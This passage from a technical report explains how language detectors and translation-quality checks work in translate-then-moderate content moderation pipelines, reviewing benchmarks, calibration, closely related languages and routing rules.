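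Quality estimation models compare a translation with its source and predict how a person would rate it. They need no reference translation, so they can run on live messages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used one to score 1,010 NLLB translations of task instructions into other languages. Its researchers inspected the lowest-scoring translations in low-resource languages and found obvious repetition in only two. The other poor translations had generally been left partly untranslated, so low scores can point to a real problem.

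An LLM can do the same job, but it produces many false alarms. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested LLMs on 50 English–German translations with serious errors, such as a wrong number or a missing negation. The stronger models found most of the errors but also marked many correct passages as wrong. They had more than a 25% chance of missing an important error. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so current ones may do better. The test excluded omissions, which a moderation system would particularly need to catch.

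#### Meaning across languages

The most direct check for unrelated text compares the meaning of the two versions. A multilingual embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even across languages. The pipeline then calculates the cosine similarity of the source vector *u* and the translation vector *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

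A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. A low value suggests the translation has lost the meaning of the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) compared ways of finding hallucinations in a set of translations that included 323 of them. Sentence similarity worked better than signals from inside the translator, and it also works with commercial services that don't expose those signals.

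Comparing embeddings of the source and its translation is less suited to catching small errors. "Kelas ini percuma" means "This class is free" in Malay and "This class is pointless" in Indonesian. The two translations share most of their words, so their vectors may be close. Comparing them with that sentence alone could not settle which is right, because each is faithful to it in one of the languages. The pipeline would need the rest of the conversation or a reliable language label. The embedding model may also be weak in the languages that the translator handles badly. If it needs a language label, that label should not come from the detector whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

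#### Setting the thresholds

Even a fairly accurate check for failed translations can flag many good ones if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 translations fail, and the check catches 80% of the failures but also flags 5% of the good translations. It would flag 80 failures and 495 good translations, so only about 14% of its warnings would be correct. That is too inaccurate to justify blocking messages automatically, but it may be acceptable if a warning only sends the original text to a second classifier that supports its language.

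The published results may not hold for harmful messages. They come largely from ordinary material such as news and task instructions, while threats and insults often use slang, unusual spelling and words that are rare in a quality model's training data. *X-Guard* suggests that translators may also be trained on little harmful text. A quality check could then flag translations of harmful messages more often because they are worse, or only because their wording is unfamiliar. A builder can tell which by having bilingual reviewers judge a sample of flagged and unflagged translations in each language, including messages already known to be harmful.

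## Choosing a language detector and reading its scores

Checks on a finished translation catch only some errors, so it helps to get the language label right first. Detectors usually return a score with the label. On chat messages, a score of 0.98 often does not mean a 98% chance that the label is correct, because of how detectors calculate their scores. Two common designs start from short runs of characters.

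### Naive Bayes over character n-grams

A character n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring characters. "El vaso" contains the three-character n-grams (trigrams) "El ", "l v", " va", "vas" and "aso". Languages use n-grams at different rates. For example, "ção" is common in Portuguese, but Spanish doesn't use it.

A naive Bayes detector works in three steps:

1. In training, it counts the n-grams in sample text for each language and turns the counts into probabilities. N-grams that never occurred get a small probability, because a zero would rule the language out completely.
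2. For a new message, it looks up the probability of each n-gram in each language and adds the logarithms. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities but avoids extremely small numbers.
3. It picks the language with the highest total.

The total for language *l* is:

*S(l)* = log *P(l)* + Σ log *P(gᵢ | l)*

Here *gᵢ* is the *i*-th n-gram in the message, and *P(l)* is the probability of language *l* before the detector reads the message. Detectors that treat all languages as equally likely can drop *P(l)*.

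The table compares Spanish and Portuguese on three n-grams from "El vaso está en la oficina". The probabilities are invented.

| N-gram | Probability in Spanish | Probability in Portuguese | Log-probability advantage for Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "El " | 0.010 | 0.001 | 2.30 |
| "est" | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| " la" | 0.012 | 0.001 | 2.48 |

The advantages add up to about 4.8, which makes the three n-grams 120 times as likely in Spanish as in Portuguese. If these are the only two candidates, Spanish gets a probability of 120/121, or about 99%.

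Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats the n-grams as independent, although neighbouring ones overlap. For example, the trigrams " la" and "la " share two of their three characters, so the detector counts much of the same evidence twice. This pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, and a score of 0.99 may be too high even when the label is right.

CLD2, an older detector from Google, and the open-source langid.py both use naive Bayes. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of this approach called UniLID. It uses word fragments of varying length instead of fixed n-grams, and it can divide the same message differently for each language. With five training examples per language, UniLID was 69% accurate on a test of 235 languages, compared with 10.5% for a fastText detector trained on the same examples. Each language also has its own set of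 probabilities, so a builder can add or remove a language without retraining the rest.

### FastText-style models

FastText is an open-source library for classifying text, and many current detectors use it. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out the calculation:

1. The model splits the message into words and the words into n-grams. It has learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each n-gram.
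2. It adds the n-gram vectors within each word, plus a vector for the word itself if the word is common enough to have one. It then averages the word vectors to get a single vector *e* for the message.
3. A linear layer compares *e* with a learned vector *b* for each language. The dot product of the two is that language's raw score, *z*.
4. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

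For language *l*, the softmax formula is:

*P(l)* = exp(*z(l)*) / Σ exp(*z(k)*)

The sum in the denominator covers every language *k* that the detector supports. Training adjusts the vectors so that the correct language gets a high probability on labelled sentences.

GlotLID and OpenLID, two detectors that appear throughout this research, share this design and differ mainly in their training data and coverage. GlotLID uses n-grams of two to five characters and vectors of 256 numbers (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023, *GlotLID*).

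Naive Bayes adds up evidence, so its scores tend to become more extreme as a message gets longer. A fastText model averages, so extra text mainly makes the average more stable, but its scores can still depend heavily on length. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID, a fastText model, gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on full sentences but only 0.31 on single words. A cutoff of 0.5 would probably reject many one-word replies, even if it rarely affected full sentences.

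### Why a high score can be wrong

Softmax divides all the probability among the languages the detector supports. Suppose a detector that supports only English, Spanish and Portuguese receives a message in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese. It cannot return Galician, and its raw scores might be 1 for English, 4 for Spanish and 7 for Portuguese. Softmax turns these into 0.2%, 4.7% and 95.0%, so the detector reports Portuguese with a score of 0.95.

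Subtracting 10 from all three raw scores would leave the percentages unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A message that fits every supported language badly can therefore get as high a percentage as one that fits a language well. Naive Bayes has the same weakness when it converts its totals into probabilities, since it also divides by the sum over the supported languages.

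*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes how missing labels caused errors in a large collection of web text. The second version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, which is also widely used, so it labelled that text Bosnian or Croatian. A manual inspection found that half of the collection's "Bosnian" was Serbian. The detector also assigned much of the computer code, broken characters and text in unsupported languages to a few labels, such as Ligurian, which the researchers call "trash bin" languages. The collection's builders had discarded predictions that scored below 0.5, but some errors remained.

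A message can also score high for one language when it contains more than one. If a message is half Spanish and half English and the raw score for Spanish is three points higher, softmax gives Spanish about 95%. The remaining 5% for English looks like ordinary uncertainty. Radoła and colleagues tested GlotLID on mixed-language sentences by accepting every language it scored above 10%. The accepted languages matched those present in only 9% of the sentences.

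When a sentence is correct in two languages, its label depends on the detector's training. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected 655 short sentences valid in both Czech and Slovak, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), and tested four detectors that always return one label. According to the paper's table, OpenLID labelled 91% of the sentences Czech and GlotLID 83%, although the text puts both above 90%. An earlier fastText detector labelled 62% of them Slovak. None of these labels is wrong, but if the sentences came from speakers of the other language, each detector would send most of them to the wrong translator setting.

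### How message length affects errors

A simple calculation shows why short messages are difficult. Assume that each n-gram favours the true language over a rival by 0.2 on average, measured in log-probability, with a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that the n-grams are independent. After *n* of them, the total advantage has a mean of 0.2*n* and a standard deviation of √*n*. The detector picks the rival when the total falls below zero, which happens with probability:

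*E* = Φ(−0.2*n* / √*n*) = Φ(−0.2√*n*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value.

| N-grams | Length in characters, if they are trigrams | Average advantage | Standard deviation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 25 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 | 102 | 20 | 10 | 2% |

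The advantage grows in proportion to the message's length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the length. At 20 characters, the minimum AWS recommends for its own detector, the error rate under these assumptions would still be about 20%. The error rate is higher for similar languages because the average advantage is smaller. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, a message would need four times as many n-grams for the same error rate.

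Overlapping n-grams break the independence assumption, so real messages contain less evidence than the table suggests. If 100 overlapping trigrams provided as much evidence as 33 independent ones, the error rate would be about 13% instead of 2%. A real detector also has many other languages to rule out, and the normal distribution is only a rough approximation for five n-grams. The table shows how errors fall with message length, but it is not a reliable way to predict a particular detector's error rate.

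The choice of detector matters most for short text. Meister and colleagues found that UniLID was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than fastText on texts of 101 to 150 characters, but only 0.3 points more accurate on texts of 1,000 characters or more. Even the shorter texts were long for chat messages.

Better training data can help with the shortest messages. Radoła and colleagues trained a detector on single words as well as full sentences. On texts of 6 to 10 characters, its F1 score was 0.14 higher than GlotLID's. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts with a given label that are in that language, and recall is the share of texts in a language that get the right label. The new detector's smaller set of labels (125, against more than 2,000 for GlotLID) doesn't explain the gain, because a version with the same 125 labels but no single-word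 training performed almost exactly like GlotLID.

### What DIVERS-Bench found

Detectors can be almost perfect when they have to separate a few Western European languages in long, formal text, as *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) explains in a survey of the field. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, measured how much of that accuracy remains on other kinds of text. They tested eight detectors on five datasets in which each text has one language label:

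- **FLORES** contains formal sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages.
- **Bloom** contains children's stories.
- **TweetLID** contains tweets, with abbreviations and informal spelling.
- **SMOL** contains professional translations into languages with little available text.
- **Common Voice** contains sentences for volunteers to read aloud.

The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with every language weighted equally regardless of how many texts it has. The last two columns show averages over the five datasets, first for all languages and then for only the languages each detector supports.

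| Detector | FLORES | Tweets | Average, all languages | Average, supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangDetect | 21.4 | 72.2 | 41.9 | 91.3 |
| LangID.py | 30.0 | 77.4 | 47.4 | 84.6 |
| CLD3 | 33.4 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Franc | 65.8 | 30.5 | 52.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenLID | 86.8 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 87.0 |
| FastText | 85.6 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| ConLID | 94.1 | 59.2 | 77.3 | 87.8 |
| GlotLID | 93.3 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 89.4 |

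ConLID, a fastText-style detector designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, scored 94.1 on FLORES but 59.2 on TweetLID, a dataset of tweets. GlotLID's score fell from 93.3 to 71.8. Informal writing probably explains part of these drops, but the datasets also cover different languages. TweetLID has only eight, so one difficult language can lower the average score considerably.

LangID.py did best on tweets, with 77.4, although it scored only 30.0 on FLORES. It supports 97 languages, so it scores zero on most of the languages in FLORES, but there are also fewer wrong labels it can assign. A platform whose users write mainly in widely spoken languages might do better with a detector like this than with one that covers 2,000 languages.

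LangDetect, which X-Guard uses to choose its routes, rose from 41.9 to 91.3 when the researchers left out the languages it doesn't support. That was the highest average in the table, but on an easier test. On FLORES, LangDetect covered 44 languages, while GlotLID covered 198. A live platform still receives messages in unsupported languages, and they still get a label. Ojo and colleagues list LangDetect as covering 24 languages, which conflicts with the 44 they scored it on, but either number is far below the 132 languages claimed for X-Guard. This gap in coverage would matter most in a pipeline that needs the exact language, not just whether a message is in English.

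Even the broadest detectors did worst on the smallest languages. On the children's stories, GlotLID scored 97.2 for the four languages with the most available data and 62.5 for the 18 with the least.

For mixed-language text, the researchers collected real examples of code-switching and published results for five of the eight detectors. They took each detector's two most probable labels and counted how often both were right. OpenLID had the best rate, 16.0% on Basque and Spanish. GlotLID reached 11.9% on the same pair, and most other results were close to zero. No detector got above 0.5% on English and Hindi. Scores for naming just one of the two languages were between 44 and 50, but these are harder to interpret because the formula gives a message at most half credit for one correct label.

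The paper has some inconsistencies, none of which affects its main findings. It gives the number of language pairs as 10, 13 and 9 in different places, and its data table lists 10. Its text gives CLD3's average for all languages as 63.6, but the results average 48.2, as its table shows. The averages for supported languages are up to about three points higher than the mean of the five scores they are based on, but correcting them would not change the ranking.

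Ojo and colleagues did not test large language models or other detectors that use the same type of neural network, the transformer. They considered these too resource-intensive for fast, routine labelling.

### Detectors and tests from 2026

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI LLMs with GlotLID on about 15,000 texts from six datasets. On 76 languages that most detectors support, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. The comparison may overstate GlotLID's advantage, because some of the texts came from Bible translations, and GlotLID's training data for many smaller languages came mainly from the Bible. Newer LLMs may also do better. But an LLM needs far more computing power per message, and this test gives a builder no reason to use one instead of GlotLID.

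The study's main contribution is a new collection of web text in 109 languages, labelled by speakers of those languages. It was a hard test for all eight dedicated detectors, and the highest F1 across all the languages was only 60.4, from GlotLID. Counting only the languages each detector supports, CLD2 led with 79.3 on 68 languages, while GlotLID scored 68.6 on 96. Even these figures may be too optimistic for moderation, because the lines averaged 216 characters and the researchers removed any shorter than 10. They also found much of the text with existing detectors, so text that no detector recognises is largely missing.

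One of GlotLID's mistakes was to label an English line listing football clubs as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. A pipeline that relied on this label would try to translate the line into English, although it was already in English. A list of names gives little evidence of any language, and a detector with 2,000 labels has many obscure languages it could wrongly assign.

Fedorova and colleagues released OpenLID-v3, which covers 194 languages and has an extra label for text that is not language, such as computer code and broken characters. Text in a language that the detector doesn't support may still get a wrong label. They warn that precision and F1 on a benchmark can be misleading, because rare languages make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic. They cite an earlier detector that had a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data, but a median precision of 5% when people checked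 the text it had collected from the web.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages on a platform are in Somali. A detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly labels 1% of the other messages Somali would give that label to 95 Somali messages and 99 others. About half of the messages on the Somali route would be in another language, even though the detector seems very accurate.

The usual ranking of detectors can also reverse on a single language. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) compared three detectors on 200 texts in five languages, 40 of them in Somali. LangDetect, the oldest, had the highest F1 for Somali at 0.88, followed by GlotLID at 0.83. The 176-language fastText detector scored 0.14 because it recognised only three of the 40 Somali texts. With so few texts, the difference between LangDetect and GlotLID could easily be chance, but fastText's failure is too large to dismiss. A builder who expected Somali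 messages could have found this failure in an afternoon with the help of one Somali speaker.

### Criteria for choosing a detector

The first criterion is **coverage**. The detector should support every language the platform's users write in, including small ones, but each extra language adds another possible wrong label. Kargaran and colleagues describe a rule that picks the most probable language from a chosen set. This would prevent an English list of football clubs from being labeled Banjar. It would also mislabel text in any language outside the set, so the set should include languages that appear only occasionally.

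Coverage also depends on how the router interprets the language codes. The 176-language fastText detector uses "als" for Alemannic German, but in the international standard that code means Tosk Albanian. CLD3 labels Hebrew with the old code "iw" instead of the current "he". If the router and translator use the standard codes, they can misroute a message whose language the detector identified correctly.

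A detector also needs to work well on the platform's own kind of text. Public benchmarks can help narrow the choice to two or three detectors, but the builder should then test these on real messages labelled by speakers of each language. For a translate-then-moderate pipeline, the most useful single figure is the share of non-English messages that the detector labels as English, because these messages skip translation. An overall F1 score doesn't show this share. If the detector labels 8 of 400 non-English messages as English, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The builder should also calculate this rate separately for short messages and for each major language.

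**Calibration** is how closely the scores match the detector's accuracy. In a well-calibrated detector, about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. A builder can check this by taking messages whose language is known and grouping them by score. If 200 messages have an average score of 0.96 but only 170 of the labels (85%) are right, the detector is overconfident in that range. Short and long messages need separate checks, because a detector can be well calibrated on one and not the other. The results are also a poor guide to messages written to mislead the detector.

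Kargaran and colleagues rejected the detector Franc as a baseline partly because it gives its top language a score of 1.0 and often scores several others nearly as high. They found GlotLID's calibration acceptable. A detector's name is not a reliable guide to its calibration. Meister and colleagues call one version of their detector "calibrated UniLID" because it adjusts some predictions, but they state that they did not measure whether its probabilities match its accuracy.

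When the scores are not reliable probabilities, the gap between the top two languages' scores may be more useful. *Language Model Adaptation for Language and Dialect Identification of Text* (2019) tested this gap as one of three measures of confidence. A small gap suggests that the two languages fit the text about equally well. Like the score, the gap can't show that both languages are wrong.

Detectors also differ in whether they can abstain. Many return a label for any input, so the application has to add its own rule, such as treating the language as undetermined when the score is below a threshold. The threshold should come from tests on the chosen detector, not from another product's settings. CLD3 comes with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but Kargaran and colleagues used 0.3 instead of 0.7 for the fastText detectors because the higher value left too many texts without a label.

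**Speed** matters less than the published comparisons might suggest. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured about 43,700 texts per second for CLD2, 13,100 for OpenLID, 3,100 for GlotLID, 520 for Franc and 66 for AfroLID. AfroLID, a transformer for African languages, would probably run faster on a graphics processor. A platform with 10 million messages a day receives an average of 116 per second. GlotLID could handle that on one machine with plenty of room for busy periods, and would add about a third of a millisecond to each message.

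A builder could use the spare capacity to run two detectors and accept a label only when they agree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and it produced the fewest false labels on all three of their general benchmarks. But the two detectors never agreed on tweets by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian speakers. A pipeline that required agreement would have sent all those users to the fallback route.

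## Deciding what to do with short text and closely related languages

A one-word reply and a full Bosnian sentence can both be hard for a language detector to identify, because either may lack evidence that separates the likely languages. "Hotel" is a word in English, Spanish, Danish and Croatian, among other languages, and "Vidimo se sutra" ("See you tomorrow") is correct in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian.

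More text usually makes the language of a short message easier to identify, but it may not help with closely related languages. The word "पानी" means "water" in both Hindi and Nepali. "This is water" is "यह पानी है" in Hindi and "यो पानी हो" in Nepali, so three words are enough to tell them apart. A Bosnian speaker, however, could write several sentences that a Croatian speaker would write the same way. The builder then has to decide whether the uncertainty matters for moderation.

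### Text with no single correct label

The Danish sentence "Vi spiser middag klokken seks" ("We eat dinner at six o'clock") is also correct in Bokmål, the more widely used of Norway's two written standards. Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)*, measured how common such sentences are. They collected 6,950 test sentences, most of them in Danish, Swedish, Bokmål or Nynorsk, the other Norwegian standard. Norwegian speakers checked the sentences that had no word unique to one of the languages. About 5% of the test sentences were valid in more than one of the four. Among sentences of fewer than six words, the share was 16%.

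These figures depend partly on the researchers' rules. For example, they accepted a sentence containing only names as valid in all four languages. They also ignored a comma that Danish allows before some clauses but Norwegian does not.

Web text may be more ambiguous. For OpenLID-v3, Fedorova and colleagues had a native speaker recheck supposedly Nynorsk web text, and 40% of the samples were also valid Bokmål. Some were only menu options from a web page.

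People also struggle with these distinctions. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger and colleagues, 2016) cites a test in which human annotators labelled 52 Portuguese sentences that a program had misclassified. They labelled only 22 correctly, about as many as they might have by guessing between Brazilian and European Portuguese, and they often disagreed with each other.

A test that allows only one label per sentence counts some valid answers as errors, so SLIDE uses two scores. Loose accuracy accepts any label that is valid for the sentence, while exact-match accuracy requires the complete set of valid labels. Loose accuracy suits a translate-then-moderate pipeline better, because a translator for any valid language can usually translate the sentence.

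### Test results for similar languages

VarDial, a workshop series on similar languages and dialects, has run competitions in which research teams test their programs on the same data. Goutte and colleagues analysed the 2014 and 2015 editions, which used short news excerpts. The languages came in groups such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, or Indonesian and Malay, with 20,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences for each language. Among entries trained only on the supplied data, the best was 95.7% accurate in 2014 and 95.5% in 2015.

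Nearly all the errors were between languages in the same group. Goutte and colleagues combined the votes of all 22 entries from 2015. The language with the most votes was correct 96.0% of the time, and the correct language was among the top two 99.5% of the time.

The 2014 winner's score fell to 90.2% on the 2015 test, counting only the languages it had learned. Goutte and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the much shorter sentences. However, two leading systems from 2015 scored over 94% on the same sentences, so part of the drop probably came from training on text unlike the test. Single words are even harder to identify. A detector that Radoła and colleagues trained partly on single words still gave the correct language an average probability of only 0.50 on them, which is a weak basis for choosing a route.

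The SLIDE researchers tested general detectors alongside models they had trained for Scandinavian languages. The table gives some of their results. All are on a scale of 0 to 100 except the time per sentence.

| Detector | Loose accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Danish F1 | Nynorsk F1 | Swedish F1 | Milliseconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, 176 languages | 80.5 | 77.7 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 92.7 | 0.01 |
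| OpenLID | 94.2 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 88.7 | 95.7 | 0.08 |
| GlotLID | 97.2 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 97.9 | 0.51 |
| SLIDE-fast | 95.7 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 0.16 |
| SLIDE-base | 98.6 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 38.41 |

Every detector did well on Swedish, so an average over the four languages would hide much of the difficulty with Danish and Nynorsk. SLIDE-base was the most accurate, but it took about 75 times as long as GlotLID on an ordinary processor.

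SLIDE's advantage also disappeared on different text. *Discriminating Between Similar Nordic Languages* (2020) introduced a collection of Wikipedia sentences in six Nordic languages. On its larger test set, SLIDE-base was 95.3% accurate, GlotLID 95.7% and SLIDE-fast 88.5%. The comparison is rough because the collection has no capital letters or punctuation and some of its labels are wrong. One sentence labelled Danish is just "atahualpa yupanqui", the name of an Argentine musician.

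The results for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian were much worse on social media. Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3 on 123 Twitter users, each represented by many tweets. It gave only 46% of the users a label that human annotators had accepted, compared with 41% for GlotLID. OpenLID-v3 labelled just 31% of the Serbian users as Serbian.

The researchers also examined a sample of errors on parliamentary speeches. About a fifth of the texts had no clear sign of their language. In others, the detector missed signs a human reader would notice. For example, "milk" is "mleko" in standard Serbian and "mlijeko" in Bosnian and Croatian, but words that Bosnian and Serbian share could outweigh this spelling difference. The errors came from two detectors used in combination, and the sample took a similar number from most types of confusion, so the shares do not show how common each problem is overall.

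Some researchers now allow a text to have more than one correct language label. *VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2024* (Chifu, Glavaš and colleagues, 2024) reports the first VarDial competition on similar languages to allow this.

### Harmless and harmful confusion

Confusing two languages is harmless for moderation if both labels lead to a translator that can handle the message. A translator set to Croatian will probably translate a Bosnian message well, so a pipeline could confuse the two thousands of times without missing more threats. The confusion is harmful if one of the labels causes the pipeline to skip translation or use an unsuitable model.

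Similar languages can still cause harmful confusion, as with "percuma" in Malay and Indonesian, or "Hun er rar", which means "She is nice" in Danish and "She is odd" in Norwegian.

#### Weighting the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table showing how many messages in each language received each label. It counts every error equally, but a builder can weight the errors by how many additional harmful messages they let through:

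*H* = Σ *n(i, j)* × [*m(i, j)* − *c(i, j)*]

Here *n(i, j)* is the number of harmful messages written in language *i* that the detector labels *j*. *m(i, j)* is the pipeline's miss rate on those messages, and *c(i, j)* is its miss rate on them after someone corrects the label. *H* is the number of extra misses that wrong labels cause.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 harmful messages. All the numbers are invented.

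| Written in | Labelled as | Messages | Increase in miss rate | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | Croatian | 300 | 1 percentage point | 3 |
| Danish | Norwegian | 150 | 2 percentage points | 3 |
| Hindi | Nepali | 40 | 20 percentage points | 8 |
| Danish | English | 20 | 60 percentage points | 12 |

Danish messages labelled English account for 4% of the errors but 46% of the extra misses, so correcting them would help much more than correcting the more common confusion between Bosnian and Croatian. The direction of the error also matters, because an English message labelled Danish still goes through a translator, which may leave it almost unchanged.

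The builder can estimate the increase in miss rate by applying the two-run comparison suggested for X-Guard to messages that speakers have already judged harmful. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. For example, if the wrong label makes the pipeline miss 20 of 100 messages it would otherwise catch, the true increase is probably between 13 and 29 percentage points.

Harmless messages need a separate matrix, weighted by the increase in the false alarm rate. Combining the two matrices requires deciding how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and a public forum.

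The message counts come from ordinary traffic, so the builder should also look for the confusion between languages that increases the miss rate most, even if it rarely happens by accident.

### Choosing a remedy

#### Abstention and the margin between labels

Many systems abstain when the highest score is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Suppose a detector gives "Vidimo se sutra" scores of 0.40 for Bosnian, 0.35 for Croatian and 0.25 for Serbian. The system would abstain under this rule, and also under a rule requiring a large margin between the top two labels. But if one translator handles all three languages well, the message does not need a fallback.

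Suppose another message scores 0.80 for English and 0.20 for Danish. It passes both rules, but if the scores are calibrated, there is a one in five chance that the text is Danish and will skip translation.

A better rule compares the expected harm of each route:

*R(r)* = Σ *P(l)* × *h(l, r)*

*P(l)* is the probability that the message is in language *l*, and *h(l, r)* is the increase in miss rate when a message in that language takes route *r*. In the invented table, leaving Danish untranslated adds 60 percentage points. If translating English as if it were Danish adds one point, the expected increase for the second message is 0.20 × 60 = 12 points on the English route and 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 points on the Danish route. The router should therefore translate the message even though it is probably English.

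With these numbers, skipping translation is better only when the probability of English is above about 98%. Including the cost of unnecessary translation would lower that threshold somewhat. An abstention sends the message to the fallback, which the builder can compare as another route with its own delays and errors.

This calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. The SLIDE paper found no threshold that consistently improved results when general detectors' scores were used to return several languages. In the OpenLID-v3 tests, a threshold of 0.5 made little difference overall, slightly improving results for OpenLID-v3 and slightly worsening them for GlotLID. Neither study measured missed harm, so a builder would need to test the rule on the whole pipeline.

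The margin is more useful when the router also considers which two languages scored highest. If the margin between Bosnian and Croatian is small, the router can use a shared route, but if the margin between English and Danish is small, it should send the text for translation. The VarDial results offer some support for this approach, since the correct language was nearly always among the top two. But that result came from the votes of 22 programs on news text, and a single detector would probably do worse on chat messages.

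#### Grouping related languages

A pipeline can replace several labels with one group label if the same translator setting works for the whole group. OpenLID-v3, for example, uses one label for eight Arabic dialects, one for two varieties of Persian, and one for Bambara and Dyula, two West African languages whose speakers can understand each other.

Grouping closely related languages removes the hardest decisions for a detector. Goutte and colleagues found that identifying the group took relatively few training examples and that almost all the remaining errors were within groups. The 2014 winner identified the group first and then the language. The OpenLID-v3 team also tried this approach but reported negative results. A moderation pipeline can skip identifying the individual language when one translator setting is enough for the whole group.

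The builder should first test the shared setting on every language in the group, especially the smaller ones. The shared setting could still mistranslate words such as "rar". Human reviewers may also need the more specific label. For example, a general Arabic label would not help a platform find someone who understands Palestinian Arabic. The pipeline can keep both labels, using the group label to choose a translator and the specific label to choose a reviewer.

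#### Using earlier messages

If a user's last ten messages were in Danish, a reply consisting only of "hotel" is probably Danish too. The pipeline can combine this history with the evidence in the new message by multiplying the odds. History is less useful when languages are very similar. In a test on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, OpenLID-v3 misclassified more than half of the users despite having many tweets from each.

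The user can also manipulate the history, because they write it. Suppose a series of harmless English messages gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of English. The next message is in Danish, and its words favour Danish by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 99 to 20 in favour of English, a probability of about 83%, so a router that picks the most likely language would skip translation. A bilingual user who changed languages without meaning to evade moderation would cause the same error. In a group chat or on a shared account, someone else may have written the earlier messages.

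Limiting the influence of earlier messages reduces this risk. If the pipeline capped the odds from those messages at 3 to 1, the same message would have about an 87% probability of being Danish. A stricter rule would let earlier messages add a possible language but never rule out one that the current message supports. The Danish message would then go to the translator whatever came before it.

#### Translating under several labels

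When a message could mean different things in different languages, the pipeline can translate it once for each plausible language. "Hun er rar" would become "She is nice" from Danish and "She is odd" from Norwegian. The moderation classifier then scores both translations. If the verdicts match, the pipeline can act without identifying the language. If they differ, it can run another check or ask a reviewer who knows both languages. When English is plausible too, the classifier should also score the original text.

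The extra translations cost money. If 10% of messages need three translations instead of one, the number of translations rises by 20%. Extra translations can also cause more false alarms. If the classifier had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of three versions, it would flag at least one of them 14% of the time. The real increase should be smaller because the versions are usually similar.

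This method fails if the correct language is not among the candidates, which can happen with very short or informal text. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID labelled one informal English fragment as Norwegian. The output checks described earlier may catch some of the resulting bad translations.

### The cost to ordinary speakers

A strict fallback blocks a message, or holds it for review, whenever the detector is unsure of its language. This affects some groups of speakers far more than others. Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID on three regional languages of Italy and accepted a label only when both detectors agreed. Precision rose from about 97% to 98.5%, but the rule excluded 45% of the Venetian texts, while the numbers of Ligurian and Friulian texts stayed about the same. A platform that held every message without an agreed label would delay nearly half of the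 messages written in Venetian.

Informal writing can have a similar effect. In the parliamentary speeches, OpenLID-v3 often gave its "not a language" label to colloquial passages with long, unpunctuated sentences. A pipeline that discarded everything with that label to remove computer code would also discard some ordinary speech.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) report in *Think Outside the Data* that poor language detection often prevents companies from matching posts with suitable moderators. They interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners who work on harmful content or language tools, mainly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One industry practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects that the moderators did not understand.

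Other participants described problems preparing data. Tamil researchers said they lost time and money checking the language of collected posts by hand. Their tools often confused mixed Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text, because the three Indian languages share many word roots. Researchers who work on Maghrebi Arabic reported confusion between Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, whose scripts overlap.

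The interviews show where errors occur but not how often. Twelve of the participants worked in universities, and only four worked in trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Much of the evidence on language detection therefore concerns research data rather than live moderation.

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, studied the same four languages through interviews, discussion groups and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. They found growing concern about wrongful removals, particularly among Tamil and Quechua speakers. Users in all four groups also complained that platforms left up hate speech and harassment, so loosening moderation alone would not address their concerns. Elswah also worked on the interview study, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

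#### A fallback that checks more

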